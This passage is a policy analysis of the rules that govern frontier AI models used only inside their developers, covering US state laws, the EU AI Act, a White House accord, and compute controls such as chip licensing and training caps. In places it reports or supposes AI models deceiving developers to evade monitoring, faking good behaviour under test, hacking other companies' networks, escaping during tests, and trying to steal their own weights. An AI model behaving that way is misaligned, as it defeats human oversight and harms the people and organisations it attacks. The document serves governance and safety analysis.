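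An executive who closely supervised a model's attack on a rival's network would probably be outside this definition, because a person was overseeing the attack. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The law therefore offers little protection against a government that uses a developer's models for its own ends.

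The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Weight theft and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury, so a developer that discovered the theft of its best unreleased model might not have to tell the state. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, which is partly why OpenAI may have had no duty to report it.

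SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if their job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company shares reports made through it with its officers and directors every quarter, but can withhold a report from anyone accused in it, which matters when the danger comes from the company's leaders. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but the final law does not. Engineers whose jobs don't include managing these risks have only California's general whistleblower law.

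### Audits in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the law's audit requirement as a significant step further. A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

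Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out how the audits will work. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

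This audit is the most substantial outside check in any of the state laws, but the auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the act, not whether its models are safe. A company could pass by faithfully following an undemanding framework. It also hires the auditor, so it could look for a more lenient one the next year. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to have both AI expertise and auditing experience, so companies may not have much choice at first. Crowell & Moring report that California has since passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

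### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The extra duties begin when a developer places the model on the market, so it is unclear whether they apply to a model that never leaves the company.

Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act's duties usually apply to models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which the act defines to include a company's "own use". The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject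 to the relevant duties. The act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt that this exemption covers a model that speeds up commercial AI development, but the boundary is untested.

The Code of Practice explains how developers can comply and binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and guard against insiders, including models that try to steal their own weights. Their reports to the European AI Office must describe how they use each model, including to develop or test other models.

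| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations, with internal-use duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, for models with a link to Illinois | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties on internal use | Framework and regular summaries | Framework and regular summaries | Framework, regular summaries and yearly audit | Risk assessment and protection against insiders |
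| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

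All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois' framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

For a large developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty equals about half an hour of revenue. The EU maximum under Article 101, which is 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion.

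### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared these laws in January 2026, before Illinois passed its own, and found gaps in how they deal with internal use.

The scope of SB 53 is unclear. It calls for a review before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but doesn't define "extensively" by number of staff, hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Two hundred researchers could work with a model for months while the company called it testing. New York's act has the same problem.

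Another gap arises because companies assess a model at particular moments but keep changing it. Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools, but the developer decides what is material. Suppose a company counts only a change of 10 per cent or more as material, and each weekly change makes its model 2 per cent better at a dangerous task. No single change would require an updated report, but after 13 weeks the model would be 29 per cent better at the task.

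Regulators also lack the information to know when to step in. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill that would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. The department would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant models would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so it would not affect a model the developer kept in-house. New York's disclosure statements partly fill the information gap, since they identify the large developers to the state but not the models those developers have.

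Kwon and Casper expect EU regulators to receive only a high-level description of a company's safety procedures if its model stays internal, because the code requires a detailed Model Report only for a model on the market. This expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal service counts as placing a model on the market, the code should require the detailed report too.

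### What an internal-use report could contain

The state laws don't specify what a summary of internal-use risk must include. Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a standard that would suit California, New York and the EU. The developer would make a safety case, examining means, motive and opportunity separately for models that misbehave on their own and for people who misuse models.

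| Source of harm | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting on its own | Skill at hacking, AI research and hiding its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved, and records of cheating | Its permissions, and how well monitoring works |
| An insider | How much more the model helps with attacks or weapons than public models do | Staff vetting and records of security violations | Number of people at each level of access, and use logs |

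Evidence about means will probably become outdated first, because a model that can't do something dangerous this year may be able to next year. Evidence about opportunity lasts longer if the company keeps testing its controls. Maheshwari and colleagues expect motive to matter most eventually, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour when tested.

The proposal also calls for figures that would show how far AI has taken over the company's own research. These include the computing power used for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, and the company's spending on AI for research compared with researchers' salaries. A government could use these figures to detect that a developer was pulling ahead, even if the developer never released the model responsible.

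The report would focus on internal systems that are riskier than anything the developer has released because they are more capable, have fewer safeguards or use a new training method that makes their behaviour harder to check. The developer would state the best counterarguments to its own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. It would send the section on insiders to the regulator confidentially, since describing its defences would help someone get around them.

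Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to submit a new report every three months, or within 14 days if a change undermines the existing safety case. A three-month schedule alone can miss the whole period in which a model is used internally before it is announced. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a company reports every 91 days and a 42-day period starts at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls due during that period is only 46 per cent.

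Even a thorough report gives limited protection against threats from a company's leaders, because they control the staff who write it and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives regulators an independent way to check it.

### The White House Accord

The voluntary counterpart to these laws is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

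- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them

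The Accord covers training, when several of the 2026 incidents began, and it doesn't depend on a compute threshold or on which state a model runs in. It is also due to bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois does. Officials and the companies announced the dates on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards they will audit against are agreed.

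Nobody can enforce these commitments directly. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that they have no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, might act against a company that misled the public about its controls. But it would be acting after the public had been misled, and the Accord's wording is vague enough that a company could often claim to have kept its word.

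The Accord also focuses on what models do and has no explicit control on employees or executives who misuse them. An independent board committee could investigate such misuse if someone told it, but the reports go to that committee, and the Accord does not require anyone to publish them or send them to a government. Crowell & Moring also point out that the companies' regular meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

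### A model used for three months and never sold

Suppose a large developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 March to 31 May 2028, its staff in California, New York, Illinois and Dublin use the model to write code and design its successor. The company never offers the model to customers. It has filed its disclosure statements and sends its state summaries at the end of each quarter.

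| Regime | What outsiders would learn | When | Could officials stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of internal-use risk, if the company's assessment covers this model | 31 March and 30 June | No, though the attorney general could sue over a broken framework or false statement |
| New York | The same kind of summary | 31 March and 30 June | No, though the attorney general could sue on similar grounds |
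| Illinois | The same kind of summary, and later a redacted audit report | 31 March and 30 June, then after the yearly audit | No |
| European Union | That the model exists, and possibly a detailed Model Report | Within two weeks of the model's reaching the threshold, if the act applies | Perhaps |
| White House Accord | The auditor and board committee would see reports on the controls | Whenever the company's own schedule provides | No, only the company could |

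State officials would first hear about the risk a month into the internal use, and the second summary would arrive a month after that use had ended. New York's office could pass the summaries to other agencies, including the attorney general. SB 53 lets California's officials do the same with incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention sharing internal-use summaries.

In Europe, Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that reduce a serious systemic risk, or to have a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawal would have little effect on a model that was never on the market, and it is uncertain whether the Commission could use a request to reduce risk to make the company stop using the model. No government review under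 Executive Order 14409 would be due, because the model has no release date.

Suppose the model breaks into another company's systems on 10 March and the developer finds out nine days later, as OpenAI did in July 2026. If the break-in met the definition of a critical safety incident, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 22 March and to California by 3 April. If nobody was killed or injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the developer might not have to report it to any of the three states.

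### The case for light rules

One argument for asking only for reports is that heavier rules would hinder research. Developers constantly make new versions of their models, and requiring approval for each could delay safety work and other work. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line between testing and use could discourage useful experiments. They suggest basing the rules on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work, whether it can access sensitive systems, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards.

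This would separate a short experiment from a model that writes most of the company's code. But tests for dangerous abilities also normally use reduced safeguards, so a criterion based on reduced safeguards would cover much of the safety research that the rules should protect. That criterion works better for deciding when a company must report than for deciding when it must wait for permission.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a good report on internal use would describe a company's most valuable research and its weaknesses. A government office that collected such reports from every developer would attract spies. Kwon and Casper reply that nuclear, banking and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets. Under Illinois' approach, an auditor may have to read documents on the company's premises, which avoids collecting the raw material in one place. The need for secrecy is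 therefore a weak reason to keep inspectors out, though it is a good reason not to publish everything.

Companies also complain about having to report to several governments. Levi and colleagues warn of a growing patchwork of state laws. The laws are fairly similar so far, though, and Latham & Watkins expects a developer that complies with California's and New York's rules to need only modest changes for Illinois until the audits begin. The revenue threshold largely exempts small companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, but a reporting duty that applies only to large companies seems unlikely to do that.

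Stronger rules would still need a penalty that works on a company that wants to keep its best model to itself. Kwon and Casper mention blocking a developer's launches until it complies with the rules on internal use, but that would only put pressure on a company that depends on new products. For a company that doesn't, they also suggest holding executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent what their internal models can do or how the company uses them.

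## Pairing release controls with limits on computing power

A company that never sells its best model still needs chips to train and run it, so a government could influence the company through its computing power without waiting for a launch. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to combine this approach, called compute governance, with model locking because a lock doesn't stop the developer's own staff from misusing the model.

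A cap on training can stop the chips before a run is complete, leaving no finished model for an employee to misuse or a thief to copy.

Caps on computing power also work better when the model's weights are encrypted. Otherwise, a developer could train a model up to the cap, move the weights to chips that don't count operations, and continue training there. Models below the cap may be worth stealing too, and a cap doesn't protect them.

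| Control | What it limits | Gap it narrows | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap | Operations that go into a model | Theft and misuse of models above the cap | Several years of research |
| Offline licensing | Total work a chip may do | Mass internal use, and use of stolen chips | Within a year as a software update |
| Limits on linking chips | Size of a connected cluster | Very large training runs | Under a year |
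| Chip registry | Nothing directly | Hidden clusters | Partial tracking in 2026 |
| Customer identity checks | Who can rent chips | Anonymous training, and use of stolen weights on rented chips | In force for some customers since November 2026 |
| Approval before training | Which runs may start | Theft and misuse of models that officials refuse | Needs a new law in the United States |

The estimates for caps, licensing and linking limits come from Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). These estimates cover only the research still needed, so getting the controls onto chips around the world would take longer.

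### Caps on training operations

A FLOP cap is a hard limit on the number of operations a chip or training run may perform. In the simplest version, each chip has a counter and stops when it reaches the limit. A developer can get around this by splitting a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap.

Counting the operations behind each model is harder to evade. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor beside each chip would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. The next chip would add its own work to the total. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and learn how many operations produced the final weights.

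Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations and a developer does five runs of that size, each starting from the weights the previous run produced. A counter that resets between runs would record five permitted runs, but the receipts would show a total of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Distillation could still defeat the receipts. A second model could start from random weights and learn from the first model's answers, so its own training history would be short. The rules would also have to count the computation behind those answers, which a developer could hide by presenting the answers as ordinary training data.

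### Licences that run out

With offline licensing, each licence lets a chip do a limited amount of computing, after which the chip needs a new one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licences to temporary passwords. When a licence expires, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can bring the new licence on a portable drive.

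The simplest version would need only new firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small, numbered file that names one chip, allows it a certain number of clock cycles and carries a regulator's cryptographic signature. The chip accepts a licence only if the signature is valid and the licence number is higher than any it has used before, which prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The chip then counts down the cycles and halts at zero.

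Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed 2 billion cycles per second, it would last 5.8 days, so chips would halt within six days of a regulator's decision to stop issuing licences. But a company that had saved ten spare licences could continue for another 58 days. Petrie suggests that, before issuing a chip's next licence, the regulator obtain signed proof from the chip that it has used up the previous one.

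The chip also needs somewhere to record the licences it has used. The safest place is a set of microscopic fuses that nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 spare fuses and each licence uses one, 5.8-day licences would keep the chip running for about 19 months. To keep it running for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, so an emergency stop could take up to 18 days.

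In 2024, Petrie thought engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary security features, although it's unclear whether it has enough protected memory. Building protection into new hardware would take two to four years.

Firmware alone would not stop someone who physically attacks the chip. This matters less for licensing than for model locking. A thief who extracts a full set of readable weights from one chip has defeated the lock everywhere. Disabling the meter on one chip frees only that chip from licensing, so an attacker would have to repeat the work thousands of times to run a large cluster without a licence.

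### Limits on linking chips

A regulator could also make frontier training harder by limiting the speed of the connections between chips or the number of chips that can be connected. Data centres could comply by installing slower cables or separating their chips into groups, and inspectors could check the wiring. Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove but would take years to introduce.

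Progress in training methods is making limits on the connections between groups of chips less useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research that Google DeepMind published in January 2025, in which training across distant groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced a model of similar quality. At that ratio, two groups that previously needed a connection of 400 gigabits per second would need only about 4. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore consider these limits a short-term measure that needs support from controls on total computation.

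Limits on linking chips also don't address mass internal use. Each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips and doesn't need fast connections to the other copies. A company that trained its model before the limits took effect could divide its cluster into small groups and run as many copies as before.

### Registries and customer checks

Caps and licences work only on chips that have them, so regulators would need to know about the rest. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry in which chipmakers report how many advanced chips they make, what the chips can do and who buys them. A second set of records would track each chip through resale and relocation. Auditors could look for chips that were missing or operating away from their registered location. The tracking would need to be largely automated, because factories make millions of these chips a year and a chip is easy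 to carry.

Identity checks would cover people who rent chips instead of buying them. A cloud company would verify the identity of anyone who wanted a large amount of computing power, record the purpose and refuse customers who didn't qualify. Banks already have to make similar checks to prevent money laundering. The US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to carry out its checks properly, which shows that governments can enforce such rules but also that a large, closely regulated company can neglect them.

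A customer could avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several cloud companies. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, six orders just under it would be more than enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶. No company would have to report its order, so to detect the run, the companies would need to share records or report smaller orders.

These identity checks help most against outsiders. Someone who has stolen a model's weights needs chips to run it, and a cloud company might notice a large order from an unknown customer. But the leading AI developers are well known to their chip suppliers, so checking their identity reveals nothing about what their staff do.

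### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers get a regulator's permission before starting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, much as American aviation officials approve a new aircraft in stages. A developer would describe the model and its training data, state how many operations it planned to use, and predict how well the model would perform at several points during training.

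Officials would use these predictions to decide what safeguards and security the run needed, and would check that both were in place before training began. The developer would have a reason to predict accurately, because underestimating the model's abilities could force it to pause partway through, while overestimating them would mean paying for security it didn't need. However, some abilities appear suddenly and are hard to foresee.

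Approval before training is stronger than model locking in one respect, because if the regulator refuses permission, the model is never made and cannot be stolen or misused internally. If the regulator grants permission, both are possible, but the developer has at least had to secure its data centres first. *Certified Safe* suggests certifying each data centre according to the attackers it can resist.

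During the review, an official could also have asked about OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach. The official might not have found the unknown flaws that let the models escape, but the lack of monitoring in those tests would have been much easier to spot.

A developer that has permission to train a model could still misuse it afterwards. Under the proposal, the regulator's final certificate would list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal, including inside the company. *Certified Safe* nevertheless classes unapproved internal use as a "deep" problem, one that needs much more work before the scheme can succeed. It compares this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests. Regulators found out when an employee disobeyed supervisors and told them. An AI developer could similarly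 show officials one version of a model and use another.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic about detecting unapproved training, partly because a 2023 executive order required large American data centres to report their location and capacity to the government. President Trump has since revoked that order, so detection is now harder than the proposal assumed. Congress would also have to create the power to require approval, because Executive Order 14409 doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

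### A cluster of 100,000 chips

The following example uses invented but plausible figures to show why a limit on training does not limit internal use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹. If the model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the run lasts

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

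or about 145 days. A cap of 10²⁶ would stop it after 29 days. Suppose, however, that the cap is higher or that officials have approved the run, so the developer finishes the model.

The developer can now use the same chips to run it. Chips usually do less useful work per second when running a model, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Assume that each manages 10¹⁴ operations per second, and that the model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. The cluster then produces

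(100,000 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (4 × 10¹¹) = 25 million tokens per second.

If one copy of the model writes 50 tokens per second, that is enough for 500,000 copies working at once.

A cap on training doesn't restrict any of this work. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't add to the operations used to train it. The developer could have half a million copies running on the day training ends, before anyone has reviewed the model for release.

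### Metering use

Offline licensing can restrict this kind of use because it counts whatever work the chip does. Suppose a thorough evaluation of the model requires a billion tokens.

| Activity | Tokens | Operations | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful task | 100 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 seconds |
| An evaluation | 1 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 40 seconds |
| A day of full use | 2.16 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1 day |

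A day of full use takes about 2,000 times as many operations as the evaluation. A regulator could therefore license enough computing power for testing without permitting mass internal use. A quota of a billion tokens a day would allow one evaluation daily, or about 230 copies of the model working around the clock, compared with 500,000 at full use.

The quota would be a serious obstacle for leaders who wanted AI to replace most of the people whose cooperation they need. They could change their own company's rules, but they could not raise the quota. It would also reduce the advantage they gain from a long hold on release, since 230 copies would speed up research much less than half a million would.

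The quota would do little to stop someone planning a single attack. A harmful task of 100 million tokens would use a tenth of one day's quota. Dividing those tokens among 700 agents, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, would give each agent about 143,000, roughly the length of a novel. If the regulator cut the quota below 100 million tokens a day, the evaluation would take more than ten days, and the attacker could still spread the task over two days.

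Metering limits the scale of use but not its purpose. Petrie's design doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another, so he expects it to be simpler to build than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, but it also can't detect misuse.

Reinforcement learning makes even the limit on scale harder to apply, because much of the training consists of running the model. Suppose the model writes 100 trillion tokens during one training run. Producing them would occupy the whole cluster for 46 days, and the regulator would have to license that use or forbid the training. If staff diverted 1 per cent of the licensed tokens, they could run 10,000 harmful tasks of 100 million tokens each.

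A developer may also begin training its next model as soon as the last one is finished. A licence to train the new model would then give the developer plenty of chip time to run the old one. The regulator could reserve a small, separate cluster for testing finished models, but it would need inspectors or more sophisticated hardware to make sure staff didn't also run them on the training cluster.

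### Chips already sold and chip tracking in 2026

When a new control is introduced, many existing chips will lack it. A firmware update could add Petrie's licensing system to those with suitable security features. Governments could require owners to install the update or, as Petrie suggests, make installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. These incentives would work on a normal business but not on someone with smuggled chips, who has no warranty to lose and doesn't buy through official channels.

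The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smuggling is already a large problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of these chips have reached Chinese buyers through other countries.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider effort on export controls. The software collects data from the servers and can estimate a chip's location from the time signals take to travel across a network. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that these estimates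 are accurate to about 20 miles at best and that Nvidia has given no start date.

Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually enough to tell which country it is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the single cluster in the example. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since a company can rent chips in another country without importing any.

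The Commerce Department had addressed remote rental two weeks earlier. BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can apply to chips already installed. Linked data centres count as one, so splitting an order between them does not avoid the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company.

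The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the training speed assumed in the example, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule is currently strict enough to prevent a frontier training run. It is less effective against the use of stolen weights. If each H100 ran the example model at the assumed speed, a restricted company could rent 750 chips and run 3,750 copies within the limit.

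Congress was also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose agreement was needed accepted the act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

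The requirement may turn out to be weak. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March didn't force companies to add tracking technology or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits would count as a security mechanism under the committee's text. Rehman has no legal training but makes the sensible practical objection that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit if they knew when it was coming.

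Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the act's tracking requirements are technically feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to questions about his account. It later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that at least rough tracking is feasible.

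Opponents also argue that such rules drive customers away. A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), recalls that Congress tightened export rules for satellites in 1998 and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. A licensing system run by the United States and its allies would therefore miss a large and growing number of chips unless China joined it. Huawei's growth came before any tracking law, however, so it can't be used to measure the effect of one.

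These measures apply to foreign customers or chips sent abroad. None limits how many operations an American developer may use for training in the United States, or how many copies of an unreleased model its staff may run. The 2026 rules could provide some of the record-keeping for a wider system, but they do not cover the internal use of American models.

### Objections to compute thresholds

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour compute thresholds because operations are easy to count and a developer knows before training begins roughly how many it will need. Capability tests can only be run once there is a model to test, and they can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

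The main objection to limits on computing power is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this, and *Certified Safe* lists it among the deep problems. It notes that on a widely used test of knowledge, Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Stix and colleagues assume, a cap of 10²⁶ operations must fall by the same factor to keep out equally capable models. After t years, it would have to be

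C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

In about 18 months, a model as good as the example, which took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, could be trained under an unchanged cap. After three years, the cap would have to be 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to have the same effect. At the training speed in the example, 750 chips could perform that many in 143 days. A limit on rented chips that prevents a frontier training run in 2026 would therefore allow a run of the same quality in 2029, even if chips were no faster.

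Regulators can lower the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less computation, and leave a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. However, a lower threshold covers more developers, including many whose models pose little danger. *Certified Safe* warns that the number of applications could become unmanageable. Training that needs less computation would also let more people prepare a run without attracting attention.

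Another objection is that training compute is an indirect measure of danger, since it misses improvements that developers make after training. *Certified Safe* would let officials review a model below the threshold if its design was unusual. Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem because it defines covered models by their hacking ability, but officials can't measure that ability until a model exists, which is too late to prevent its theft. A regulator could use compute to decide which training runs to examine, then use capability tests to decide what the developer may do with the resulting model.

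### The power of whoever issues licences

An authority that issues chip licences would have more immediate power than one that holds the key to a locked model. The key holder can prevent a new model from leaving its developer, while the licensing authority can also stop services already in use, including those in hospitals and banks, by refusing to renew the licences of the chips that run them. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to switch the model off. With offline licensing, the chips would stop without the company's cooperation.

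Petrie doesn't specify who should issue licences but thinks it probably shouldn't be the chipmakers, which might approve them too readily to avoid bad publicity from refusals. Several parties could share the power, as with the key to a locked model. Petrie suggests, for example, requiring signatures from two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. The chipmaker's key for approving firmware would need equal protection, because a thief could use it to remove the licensing system.

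The length of a licence affects how much harm a mistake or an abuse of this power could do. With licences of a few days, a regulator could quickly stop a dangerous training run, but a political dispute or a cyberattack on the licensing office could shut down data centres within a week. Licences of several months would give owners time to appeal, but a company could continue misusing its model during that time.

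Reducing a chip's speed when its licence expires would be less drastic than shutting it down. If the example cluster fell to 1 per cent of its normal capacity, it could still run 5,000 copies of the model. That might keep essential services going, but it would also be more than enough for a harmful task of 100 million tokens.
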